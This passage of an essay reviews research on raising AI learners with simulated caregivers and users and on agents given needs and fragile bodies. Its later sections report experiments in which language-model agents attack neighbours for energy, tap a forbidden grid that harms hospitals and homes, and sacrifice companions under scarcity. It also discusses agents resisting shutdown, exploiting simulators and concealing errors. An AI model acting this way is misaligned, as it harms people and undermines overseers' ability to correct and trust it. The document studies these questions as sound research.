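The answer may depend on what the learner is supposed to acquire. Watching people can show it what they count as fair, how they apologise and what hurts them. It is less clear that watching can make the learner care when it has hurt somebody itself. In Byrnes's own scheme, Approval Reward depends on how other people feel about the learner, and the people in a video don't feel anything about it. The learner might make up for this by imagining what Byrnes's admired characters would think of it, but it would first have to care about being liked.

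With language models, developers could test more cleanly than psychologists can with babies whether a learner needs a caregiver who responds to it. They could raise one learner with a responsive simulated caregiver and give a second learner of the same design a recording of everything that caregiver said and did. Both would receive the same words in the same order, but only the first could influence them. If the two later treated others equally well, watching would have been enough for that design.

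The result would also affect whether simulated caregivers are needed. Suppose watching could replace nine-tenths of the 5,000 hours of conversation in Byrnes's example. Ten copies of the learner could split the remaining 500 hours and, with real people talking to them in shifts, finish in about two days, compared with 7.3 days for the simulated childhood. Developers could then use recordings of real people for most of the upbringing and live people for the rest. The case for a simulated parent is strongest if a learner needs thousands of hours of someone responding to it, but then neither a replayed body nor a scripted grandfather would be enough.

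## Assistants trained with simulated people and tested with real ones

Developers already train AI assistants with simulated people, because training with real people is slow and expensive. A user simulator is a language model that plays the human side of a conversation. It responds to whatever the assistant says, unlike a replayed body or a scripted grandfather. The assistants later talk to real people, so researchers can measure how much of the training carries over.

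### One assistant, four simulated users

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one assistant, changing only the simulated user each copy practised with. The assistant was a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, and the simulated users all came from a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion.

The simplest simulated user was a role-player, a model told that it was a human user with a goal such as getting a text rewritten. The team asked it to be vague, put in little effort and make occasional mistakes. Most earlier work trained assistants with this kind of simulated user, which requires no human data. A second role-player started from a real person's opening message, taken from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and OpenAI's models. A third also received a persona, drawn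 at random for each conversation, such as a careless typist or an impatient user who complains that replies are too long.

The team fine-tuned the fourth simulator on about 269,000 real conversations from WildChat, training it further to predict each of the user's messages from the user's goal and the conversation so far. Every training conversation closed with a marker showing that the user had left, so the simulator also learned when to end a conversation. The role-players almost never ended one.

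During training, the assistant and a simulated user exchanged up to five messages each. Two other language models then read the conversation and scored the assistant from 0 to 10 for helpfulness. These judges knew the user's goal, but the assistant had to work it out. The assistant held five conversations about each goal, and training made it more likely to respond as it had in the higher-scoring ones. One training run used roughly 100,000 simulated conversations.

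The team then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with an AI's help. Each person saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side, chose the better one and continued from there, for at least five turns. Participants preferred the assistant trained with the simplest role-player to the original, untrained assistant 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance (95% interval 46.5% to 54.9%). They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the original 58.1% of the time (54.3% to 61.8%) and to the role-player's assistant 57.3% of the time. They often found the replies from the simulator's assistant personal and attentive to context. They found the role-player's assistant thorough but stiff, with too many bullet points.

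People tried only the simplest of the three role-players. For the others, the evidence comes from WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes only the final reply. Each conversation has a checklist of about eleven things a good reply should do. Three language models that were not used as judges during training check which of these the reply does.

| Simulated user in training | Checklist items met | Wins against untrained assistant on WildBench | Wins against untrained assistant with real people |
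|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – | – |
| Role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-player, real opening message | 56.6% | 59.9% | not tested |
| Role-player, real opening message and persona | 57.7% | 61.3% | not tested |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Real opening messages and personas together closed about half the gap between the simplest role-player and the fine-tuned simulator. Most of that improvement came from the opening messages. The assistant trained with both beat the one trained with real opening messages alone 51.0% of the time, a difference within the margin of error.

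Using a larger model to role-play users did not reliably improve the assistants trained with it. Assistants trained with newer role-players of 14 and 32 billion parameters met 57.5% and 59.2% of checklist items, compared with 57.7% for the original. With fine-tuned simulators, the score did rise with size, from 60.7% at 7 billion parameters to 64.8% at 32 billion. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-player writes more fluently but no more like a user, whereas a larger fine-tuned model comes closer to the real variety of users.

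### The user as the environment

Their explanation treats the user as part of the learner's world. In reinforcement learning, an environment has a transition function, which gives the probability of what the learner will observe next:

P(oₜ₊₁ | oₜ, aₜ).

For a robot, oₜ is its sensor readings, aₜ is a movement, and physics determines what comes next. For an assistant, oₜ is the conversation so far, aₜ is its reply, and the user determines what comes next. An unrealistic user distorts an assistant's training just as unrealistic friction distorts a robot's training in simulation. Simulated users answer so predictably that the assistant trains on only a narrow range of conversations and becomes good at those, while real people phrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed.

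The team checked this by pairing each assistant with simulators it had not trained with. When the assistants talked to the simplest role-player, the one trained with that role-player scored 88.5 out of 100 and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7. When they talked to the fine-tuned simulator, they scored 72.9 and 82.5, a difference of 9.6 points instead of 0.2. To check that the second assistant wasn't just benefiting from a simulator it had trained with, the team fine-tuned another one on different WildChat conversations. The scores hardly changed, at 73.0 and 82.8. Developers who had tested the two assistants only with the role-player would have thought them equally good.

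Writing personas by hand is a form of domain randomization, and it depends on somebody thinking of the right ones. A model fine-tuned on records of real behaviour learns the range of reactions from those records, so nobody has to list the ways people differ. A developer could try simulating parents this way, by fine-tuning a model on recordings of families.

Such a parent would work best while the learner still behaved like the children in the recordings. Suh and colleagues note the same problem with their own simulator. An assistant changes during training and may steer conversations until they are unlike any in the data from real users. The simulator's replies may then become unrealistic, and the assistant can learn to exploit them. The researchers suggest starting each practice conversation from a real one and simulating only a few turns, or collecting new human conversations as the assistant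 changes. A learner that thinks much faster than a child, or has no body, would stop resembling the recorded behavior sooner than a writing assistant does.

It is also unclear how much the simulated user contributed. The team trained another assistant without one, by having it write the next reply in a real conversation and scoring only that reply. This assistant met 61.0% of WildBench's checklist items, compared with 61.5% for the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator. WildBench favours the method without a simulator, since it also tests single replies to real conversations. Over whole conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator did slightly better with each of five different simulators. No human participants compared the two. These results show little difference between a learner that takes part in conversations and one that only watches them.

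### Simulated customers

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared the simulators with people. They used τ-bench, a test in which a customer asks an AI agent for help with tasks such as changing a flight or returning a purchase. A language model normally plays the customer. In this study, 451 people and 31 language models played the customer in the same 165 tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and then rated the agent.

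The researchers summarize the comparison in a User-Sim Index, the average of six scores from 0 to 100:

USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 · (1 − ECE) + Eval] / 6.

D1 covers style, such as politeness and message length. D2 covers how much information customers give and how early, D3 how they ask for clarification and express doubt, and D4 signs of frustration, accusation or a change of plan. Each of these averages several features. If a feature has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

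100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H).

For example, 15.3% of people's messages contained a polite expression, compared with 49.0% of GPT-4o's, so GPT-4o scores 100 · 30.6 / 64.3 ≈ 48 for politeness. ECE (expected calibration error) is the average difference between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers, across groups of tasks of similar difficulty. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's.

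When the researchers compared groups of people with one another, they scored 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and the worst 46.9.

The transcripts show that the difference comes from how people write. People used three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier but doesn't know the order number. The human participant typed little more than a name and postcode when asked, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, said without being asked that it had forgotten the order number, and finished in three turns. In another task, when the agent had the wrong reservation, the person replied "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o apologized for its own uncertainty and suggested something else the agent could do in the meantime.

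Customers like this make the agent's job easier. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones.

The simulators also gave too much praise, at least for some things. The researchers looked closely at GPT-5.1, whose ratings were about as accurate as the average simulator's. On a three-step scale, it rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 steps higher than people did, and its ratings for willingness to use the agent again were also much higher. But its ratings of whether the agent had completed the task were slightly lower than people's. The inflated ratings were about how pleasant the interaction had been, which a simulated customer does not experience.

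Asking for a more difficult customer did not solve the problem. When the researchers prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back, and show frustration after errors, its index on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the share of its messages with emotional language fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) reports index scores for customers scripted to be difficult in particular ways. A customer that wrote in fragments scored higher than the standard one, with 72.0 against 67.5 in airline tasks and 79.6 against 72.0 in retail. An emotional customer scored lower than the standard one, with 60.2 in airline tasks and 66.6 in retail. Instructions may be enough to make a model imitate how people type, but not how they express frustration.

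Two features of the study by Zhou and colleagues limit what it can show about frustration. The D4 score counts angry or accusing words anywhere in a conversation, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake. The human participants, like the simulators, were playing a part. They were paid and had no trip of their own at stake, so customers who had really lost a flight might differ even more from the simulators.

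### Better models as better actors

More capable models were not consistently more realistic. Zhou and colleagues compared the index with the models' positions in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes, and found a clear relationship only among the GPT models. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, but the later and more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, scored 61.8, and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2.

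Models fine-tuned to imitate people did no better, which seems to contradict Suh and colleagues. UserLM-8B scored only 62.0, though its makers trained it on WildChat users much as Suh and colleagues trained their simulator. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to trouble following complicated instructions. Their simulated customers had to follow a detailed brief, whereas Suh's simulated users needed only a general goal. UserLM sometimes began by introducing itself as the customer service agent. A simulated parent fine-tuned on family recordings might likewise sound natural but lose track of who the child is and what happened yesterday.

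Later tests with newer models gave mixed results. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, found that an agent run by GPT-5.5 succeeded in 82.4% to 84.4% of τ-bench tasks when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the customer. They give 63.6% for real people, the same figure Zhou and colleagues obtained with the older GPT-5.2 agent, so a better agent may explain part of the difference. *Rufus-Air* (2026) compares simulated customers while keeping the agent the same. One agent's score on retail tasks rose from 57.0 to 80.7 when Claude Sonnet 5 replaced Claude Sonnet 4 as the customer, and Sonnet 5 produced the highest scores in all twelve comparisons. There were no human customers, so the results can't show whether Sonnet 5 was too helpful or Sonnet 4 too confused.

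Phan and colleagues also built their own 9-billion-parameter simulator. They trained it on human conversations, on people's reports of what they had been thinking, and on thirteen awkward habits, such as changing the requirements halfway through. In a comparison with real conversations, its behaviour matched people's 94.0% of the time, against 80.6% for Claude Opus 5. Agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with nine other simulators, averaging 29.5 against 26.1. That test involved no real people, and the study by Suh and colleagues shows why testing with people is worthwhile.

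Not all of the newest models are too agreeable when they simulate users. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took WildChat conversations in which the assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and had five recent models write the user's next message. Huang measured how much more often users pushed back after a challenge than after an endorsement. The same kind of difference is used to measure the contingency of a mother's smiles.

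| User | Pushback after challenge | Pushback after endorsement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 17.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 |

Four of the five simulated users pushed back more than people did. Only the comparison for Luna was planned in advance. The Claude models played users in just 200 conversations, so their exact figures are uncertain. Luna argued as often with an assistant that agreed with it as with one that didn't.

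Luna was responding instead to whether the assistant was right. It pushed back 16.2% of the time when the assistant endorsed a correct belief and 58.1% of the time when the assistant endorsed a mistaken one. Real people pushed back 7.2% and 12.2% of the time. In one conversation, the user had a mistaken argument about why nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed with part of it. The real user repeated the argument, while Luna, playing that user, explained what was wrong with it. Huang then told Luna to use only knowledge that the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. This brought the overall difference close to people's, but Luna still disputed mistaken challenges about as often as before.

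A parent played by such a model might consistently respond to the wrong thing. If a child shouts that dinner is disgusting, most parents react to the rudeness, but a fact-checking parent would consider whether the claim is true.

### Patience and praise in a simulated parent

Too much praise spoils training when it hides the difference between good and bad conduct. The method that Suh and colleagues used compares conversations about the same goal, so a judge that added two points to every score would change nothing. But one parent might show approval after 90% of a learner's gentle acts and 20% of its rough ones, and another after 95% and 85%. The second parent approves more often, but the contingency of her approval (the difference between the two rates) is only 0.1, compared with 0.7 for the first.

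Simulated people can show this indiscriminate warmth. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked with four AI models, partly about their own values and emotional wellbeing. GPT-4o then played each person in a repeat of the experiment. On a ten-point scale of flattery towards the assistant, the real users averaged 1.18 and the simulated ones 3.41. The real users became friendlier after the assistant had been friendly. The simulated users were friendly from the start and stayed that way whatever the assistant did, much like the mothers on replayed film who kept smiling at their babies.

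Real people are also imperfect judges. Kirk and colleagues trained two of the four models on people's preferences. Those models became more flattering and more eager to form a relationship, and participants preferred them. With real parents, responses would again depend on what the learner does, but the learner could still discover that people enjoy flattery.

Another problem is that the standard simulated customer never loses patience. A real customer's annoyance gives an agent a reason to change what it is doing, and if the customer hangs up, the agent can't recover from the failure. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the standard simulated customer can't leave because its willingness to pursue the goal is fixed in advance. The paper also describes ConvApparel, a Google study of shopping conversations in which the researchers told a simulated shopper to quit if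 it became too annoyed. It still behaved unlike real shoppers. A learner whose parent never tires or leaves gets no practice in noticing when someone has had enough or in repairing a relationship after a rupture.

In the study with human participants, training with an unrealistic partner did no measurable harm. The assistant trained with the simplest role-player ended up about as good as the untrained one. The risk might be greater when a learner is acquiring values rather than writing habits, such as how many bullet points to use. If it spends thousands of hours with simulated people who never mind being lied to or interrupted, it may come to believe that real people don't mind either, and treat them accordingly.

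A simulated parent need not be as irritable as the average person. Developers might reasonably want a better parent than most children have, and a high User-Sim Index would then be the wrong target. The learner would still need to meet ordinary people in its simulated world, including some who are tired, unfair or in a hurry. The approach of Suh and colleagues suits this purpose better than the index, because they judge a simulated partner by how the learner later behaves with real people. They also found that some obvious similarities between simulated and real people, such as average word length and capitalization, had little to do with how well an assistant turned out.

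### The same experiment for values

All of these studies involve adults. The conversations last a few turns or a single task, and most of the measures concern helpfulness or resemblance to human users. The assistants in the study by Suh and colleagues were very small by current standards. A 58.1% preference for one writing assistant is not enough to conclude that a fine-tuned simulated parent would raise a kinder learner.

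But developers could adapt the design by starting with several copies of one learner and raising each differently. One would have a role-playing parent, another a parent fine-tuned on family recordings, and a third only the recordings. A fourth would get no upbringing, and if the budget allowed, a fifth could spend the same number of hours with real people. All would have the same drives, judges and amount of training. Afterwards, each learner would work with strangers who did not know how it had been raised.

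The researchers should create situations in which treating someone well puts the learner at a disadvantage. They should not ask the strangers which learner they liked best, given how the participants in *PRISM-X* responded to flattery. For example, the researchers could arrange for the learner to make an error in a person's document that the person is unlikely to notice, where admitting the error would lower its rating. Because they planted the error, they would know whether the learner had been honest. They could also test whether it keeps a promise after the person has stopped checking, or breaks off a task when the person is upset. A week later, they could ask the person whether its advice had turned out well.

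The trial would have to be large, because serious lapses may be rare. If two learners conceal an error in a share p₁ and p₂ of conversations, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level needs about

n = 7.84 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent conversations with each learner. For rates of 2% and 1%, that is about 2,300. Suh and colleagues needed only about 90 people for each pair of assistants, since every participant made at least five choices and every choice counted.

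The researchers should also run the same situations with the simulated parent as the person affected. The difference between the two rates of concealment would measure a gap in honesty, similar to the performance gap roboticists measure. A learner that admitted mistakes to its parent but hid them from strangers would have learned to be honest only in the setting where it was trained.

Ethics would limit what such a trial could test. Researchers can plant a wrong date in somebody's essay, but they can't let a learner ruin a participant's finances to see whether it would confess. The results would therefore cover only small temptations and people the learner hardly knows.

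## Artificial agents with needs and bodies that can fail

In a trial of that kind, the learner would have almost nothing to lose. Admitting a mistake might lower its rating, but nothing it did to people could injure it. Some researchers think this is why AI systems have no real concern about harm, and that a learner must itself be vulnerable to injury before anyone else's injuries can matter to it.

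Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, point out that engineers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without asking whose goals they are. A living thing has goals of its own because it must keep its body in a condition in which it can survive, a process biologists call homeostasis. Feelings are the mental expression of how well it is doing this. Man and Damasio propose robots that regulate their own condition in a similar way and might therefore care about what they do. Nothing is good or bad for a machine that has no such condition to maintain, so it seems to have no reason to mind when something is bad for someone else.

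Even if that is right, an animal can care about its own injuries and nobody else's. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), including Damasio and Rousse, try to show how self-concern could lead to concern for others. Their agent is part of the world it acts in, so events can wear out its sensors, weaken its limbs or damage the program that chooses its actions. It drifts towards a terminal state, in which it can no longer do anything, unless it keeps working to prevent this. To delay that state for as long as possible, it should seek empowerment, the control over its own future that Cannell's learners also want from the start. Other agents can widen or narrow the futures open to it, so it has reason to keep its partners in good condition. It may even come to treat a partner it can predict and rely on as an extension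 of itself.

These reasons for kindness apply best to partners who are useful and reliable. One job the team has in mind for such machines is eldercare, where a frail patient with dementia may be neither. The team expects cooperation to benefit agents that depend on each other enough, but a very capable AI might depend on people less every year. Members of Rousse's drug cartel are also mortal and rely on one another, but this does not make them kind to outsiders.

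The argument is more convincing about caution. Smashing a glass jar is much harder to undo than taking off its lid. An agent that had lived with damage it couldn't reverse might learn to avoid drastic actions, even for a large reward. Such caution would be valuable in a powerful AI, but it would cover only losses the agent counts as its own.

### Sharing food

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested whether agents with needs learn to help each other, extending experiments they had first described in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024). Their agents receive homeostatic reward, which is reward for bringing an internal state closer to the level the agent needs:

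r = β(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁).

D is the agent's drive, which is the distance between its internal state and its set point. The positive constant β sets the scale. An agent earns reward when this distance shrinks and loses reward when it grows. The agents are also vulnerable, which Yoshida and Man define as having a body that becomes harder to look after as its condition gets worse. The robot that learned to say "maba" when it was hungry had needs but was not vulnerable in this sense, because hunger never impaired its ability to talk.

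The simplest experiment is based on one with capuchin monkeys, which will share food through a mesh with a monkey that has none. At each step, one agent can eat or pass food to a partner that has no other supply. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step. The session ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

The researchers compared four kinds of giver. One knew and felt only its own need, and another could also see its partner's energy. For a third, the partner's need entered its own drive, so that

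D = D_giver + w · D_partner, with w = 0.5.

The fourth had both the information and this coupling. Only the two coupled givers learned to keep their partners fed. Seeing its partner starve made no difference to a giver that gained nothing from feeding it. The giver with coupling but no information passed food very often, apparently as a precaution. The giver with both passed it more selectively, when its partner's energy was low.

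This example uses invented numbers to show how the weight w works. Both agents have a set point of 100, the drive is the squared distance from it, and the giver hands over 5 units of energy.

| | Energy | Squared distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giver | 95 → 90 | 25 → 100 | loses 75 |
| Partner | 60 → 65 | 1,600 → 1,225 | gains 375 |

The giver gains overall only if 375w is more than 75, so it shares if w, the weight it puts on the partner's need, is above 0.2. At a weight of 0.5, it shares. But if the giver has only 80 units, it loses 225 by making the same gift, so it shares only if the weight is above 0.6. At 0.5 it keeps its food, although its partner is far hungrier.

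In this arithmetic, the giver's own need only counts against sharing. A giver that needed nothing would lose nothing by sharing, so any weight above zero would be enough to make it share. The helping therefore comes from the coupling and not from the giver's vulnerability. The experiments support this, because the uncoupled agents had the same fragile bodies and did not learn to help, even in an open field where either agent could have an accident and lie immobile until the other brought food.

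The partner's death ended the session for both agents, but this gave a well-fed agent no selfish reason to keep its partner alive. An agent earns reward only by reducing a need, so a well-fed one has no further reward to gain and loses nothing when the session ends. The experiments are therefore not a fair test of the claim that an agent that tries to stay alive will look after its partners. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite simulations in which the agent does have a reason to avoid death, because it tries to keep as many actions and states as possible open to itself. One such agent gave up some of its own freedom so that a simulated pet could move around more. The programmers had coupled the two in another way, by counting the pet's states along with the agent's own.

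### Reading another's need

An agent's own needs may still help it to understand someone else's. In another experiment, the giver could not see its partner's energy, only an "expression" made of five numbers that a fixed formula produced from that energy. The same formula produced expressions from the giver's own energy, so the giver could learn from its own expressions which ones went with which level of need and apply this to its partner. The table shows the average number of steps both agents survived in a corridor where the giver had to fetch food from one end and carry it to the other.

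| Giver | Learned from its own expressions | Did not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Sees partner's expression | 342–356 | 295–368 |
| Partner's need enters its drive | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,625–2,812 | 1,125–1,182 |

Cells with two figures show results for two ways of presenting the expression. Learning clearly benefited the givers with both, but its benefit is less certain for those with coupling alone, whose results varied widely. Understanding the partner again did not help a giver whose drive did not depend on it.

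This is the best evidence here that a learner should have needs of its own, but it depends on both agents expressing need in exactly the same way. A learner whose equivalent of hunger is a low battery would have little basis for guessing what a teenager means by slamming a door.

*Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) separately supports the main result. Sanyal built an agent that plans only for its own internal state. Access to a partner's state did not change its behaviour, but when Sanyal coupled the partner's state to the agent's own, the agent fetched food and passed it on. The helping stopped when Sanyal switched the coupling off or shuffled the partner's signal. In a one-step version of the task, the agent switched from eating to sharing at a coupling weight of about 0.91, so a weight that produces sharing in one setting may not do so in another. Coupling also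 did not guarantee a rescue when the agents' bodies used energy faster.

### Who sets the weight

The researchers chose w = 0.5, so their agents learned how to help, but not that a partner's hunger should count, or count half as much as their own. In a world with more than two inhabitants, developers would also have to decide how much strangers, rivals and animals count. Cannell would let the weight on others grow during childhood, but developers would have to write that rule too. If they settle all of this before the upbringing starts, they have already made the most important moral decisions.

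If the learner sets the weight, it may learn to ignore its partner instead of helping. In the example above, a partner at 60 adds 0.5 × 1,600 = 800 to the giver's drive. Sharing 5 units lowers the giver's total drive by 112.5, whereas setting the weight to zero would remove all 800 at once. People do something like this when they cross the road to avoid a beggar. A learner that judged need by expressions could also get relief by making its partner look content, as Byrnes's AI does with heroin drips. The agents in these experiments could not try this because they could only move around and get, eat or pass food.

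A real upbringing teaches children whom to include, and perhaps a simulated one could do the same by adjusting weights that start above zero. It would need some protection against a learner that adjusts those weights for its own comfort.

### An agent that asks for protection

A vulnerable agent that can use language can also stay alive by persuading somebody to look after it. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, published by Sixin Chen and Taizhou Chen in August 2026, describes an agent they built to study this. Its health starts at 350 and can only fall. Damage has more effect as the agent weakens, and it dies when its health reaches zero.

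In each encounter, a simulated partner asks the agent for something, either politely or in a businesslike way. The agent can refuse silently, refuse and appeal for protection, answer and appeal, or answer and propose an exchange. Answering reduces its health more than appealing alone does. The partner then either protects the agent from the wear of that encounter or lets the damage happen. Over up to 60 encounters, the agent learns which reply works with which kind of request. It chooses a reply by estimating how much life each one is likely to leave it.

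Some agents grew up among partners who responded to an appeal if it followed a polite request, and to an exchange if it followed a businesslike one. Others grew up among partners with the opposite habits and learned the opposite rule. In one group of 200, agents lived about 1.4 encounters (about 5%) longer as adults when they used what they had learned about styles and partners than when they had to ignore those differences.

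The researchers then split each adult's life into different versions. In one, damage accumulated as before. In another, the agent suffered the same damage during an encounter, but the program restored its health before the next one and left its memory intact. Choosing the right reply still raised the chance of protection by about 30 percentage points and still saved the agent some health during the encounter. But that health benefit was exactly zero at the start of the next encounter, so the agent's success no longer affected its future.

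The zero follows from the design, because restoring everyone's health removes any difference in health. More interestingly, the agent still distinguished the two kinds of request after the reset and chose replies to suit them, now for points instead of survival. But it had learned this social skill when damage lasted, so the test doesn't show whether an agent whose health was always restored would learn it equally well.

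The agent learns to win protection from its partners, but that doesn't mean it learns to care about them. The partners follow scripts and have no needs, and they matter to the agent only as a source of protection. It learns which ones respond to appeals and which prefer bargains. When the researchers introduced a partner who behaved unlike the others, the agent learned that partner's habits too, which helped it live about three encounters longer. A good diplomat or a good con artist would have the same skills. Babies also cry for protection before they care about anyone, but they have other drives that help to turn dependence into affection. If nothing tied a vulnerable learner to its caregiver's needs, it might only become very good at managing her.

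### Parents with backups

A simulated caregiver could be as fragile as the learner while the simulation runs, but developers can usually restore a program from a stored copy. Suppose a caregiver with 5,000 days ahead of her considers running into a fire to attempt a rescue, with a 10% risk of being destroyed. She would lose an average of 500 days. If the developers could restore her from a copy saved every night, she would lose at most a tenth of a day on average, so the attempt would no longer be brave.

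Christov-Moore and colleagues distinguish a true terminal state from the end of an ordinary training session, after which the program resets everything. They allow that an agent's end could be final from its own perspective even if somebody outside might restore parts of it. A caregiver who didn't know she had a backup would therefore believe the risk she took was real. This would bring back the deception that made Cannell's simbox awkward to leave, and the caregiver would now be deceived too.

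What happens after the learner hurts its simulated mother may matter more for the learner. If it breaks her arm and developers reload yesterday's copy of her, her arm is whole and she has forgotten the incident. Developers could instead make her injuries and memories last, and decide that if she dies, she does not come back during that learner's childhood. The learner would then face lasting consequences, but the language model playing her would still lose nothing, and might be playing a thousand other mothers at the same time.

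So a rule against restoring characters can create real consequences without shared risk. None of these experiments shows whether a learner needs both. The food-sharing agents learned to help without being strictly mortal, since their training ran for up to 20 million steps and a new session began whenever one ended in starvation.

### What agents do to survive

A fragile learner might conclude that it should look after itself. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a drive to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They argue, but don't test, that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction more readily because it shares people's priorities.

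In principle, at least, an agent can have needs without wishing to continue existing. As the food-sharing formula shows, an agent can want to eat when it is hungry and have no reason to prolong its existence once it is satisfied. An agent that seeks empowerment over a long future does have such a reason, because shutdown would leave it with no empowerment. Developers who want the first kind of agent would have to avoid accidentally building the second.

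Language models bring a further difficulty because their training data includes many stories about survival. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put them in a simulated world where each agent used up energy and died when it ran out. The instructions included the rules but no goal of surviving. In one test, two agents were next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Either could share its energy, or kill the other and take what it had. The researchers also tried adding a sentence to tell the agent it was a player in a simulation game.

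| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked, told it was a game | Shared, told it was a game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 100% |

All the percentages are multiples of a sixth, so each condition probably had only about six trials. Masumori and Ikegami interpret the results as evidence of survival instincts that the models absorbed from human writing. But a single instinct doesn't easily explain the results of another of their tests, in which they told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a strip of lethal poison. GPT-4o complied in a third of trials, down from all of them when the path was safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had attacked its neighbour half the time, walked into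 the poison every time. The models may have been continuing whatever kind of story the situation suggested, which would also explain why one sentence about a game could change their behaviour so much.

Some tests lead the model rather strongly toward the story. A prompt in *Survive at All Costs* (2026) has the model choose between preserving itself and obeying laws and ethics. The model must answer twice, once with thoughts to show users and once with "true inner thoughts" that nobody will know, which is practically an instruction to play a character with a secret.

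In Mohammadi and Yavari's (2025) *Survival at Any Cost?*, the agents can also endanger people outside the game. Four copies of a model each lose a unit of power per turn and try to last thirteen turns. They can draw on a shared battery, give each other power, or tap a forbidden grid that supplies hospitals and homes. Their prompt includes a warning that tapping the grid does direct harm to humans. Even in the harshest version, all four could survive if each took 2.5 units from the battery.

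Five of the eleven models changed how often they broke the rule depending on how scarce power was. When power was scarce, Qwen 2.5 72B tapped the grid an average of 31.3 times per game, out of a possible 52. It still did so 19.7 times when every agent started with enough to survive, so need can't fully explain its behavior. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never tapped the grid. Hardly any model gave power to another agent, and agents that didn't tap the grid often died even though fair sharing would have saved them.

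The researchers then gave two of the models with the most violations a kind of guilt. After an agent tapped the grid, the program added a sentence to its next prompt saying that it felt guilty and had an impulse to put things right. After an agent cooperated, the added sentence expressed satisfaction. Under scarcity, Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate of violations fell from 69% to 15% and Qwen's from 60% to 13%, and agents began to apologise and share. Putting the moral and emotional instructions in the prompt from the start worked about as well for Gemini (8.5 violations per game, compared with 8.2) but much worse for Qwen (20.8, compared with 6.9). The program only described the guilt in words, and the models then acted as guilty people do in their training text.

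Later work also finds that scarcity affects how agents behave. *The Energy Society* (2026) gives agents a budget they need to keep running and deducts from it for every word they generate, including when they think. In the competitive version, agents sometimes gave each other self-serving advice. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents share a fishery and can fine one another, move resources or expel a member. Governing themselves raised the rate at which the whole group survived by 22.5 percentage points when there was enough for everyone, but this advantage disappeared under scarcity. Agents then sacrificed their companions and sometimes themselves while expressing ethical concern, and a single sentence of framing again affected how readily they did so. Groups with savings were much less inclined to expel anyone.

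All this is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which a giver with 80 units keeps the food that a giver with 95 would share. Agents with needs are most likely to help when they have something to spare. Developers who give a learner needs should probably let it grow up in reasonable comfort, with occasional shortages but no permanent emergency, as most human parents try to do for their children.

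### What a suffering learner would be owed

A robot vacuum cleaner goes back to its charger when its battery runs low. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) raises the question of what separates a robot with a low battery from one that feels bad about having a low battery. None of the experiments above answers this question. Sanyal explicitly makes no claim about consciousness or moral status, and there seems to be little reason to worry about an agent whose whole body is one number.

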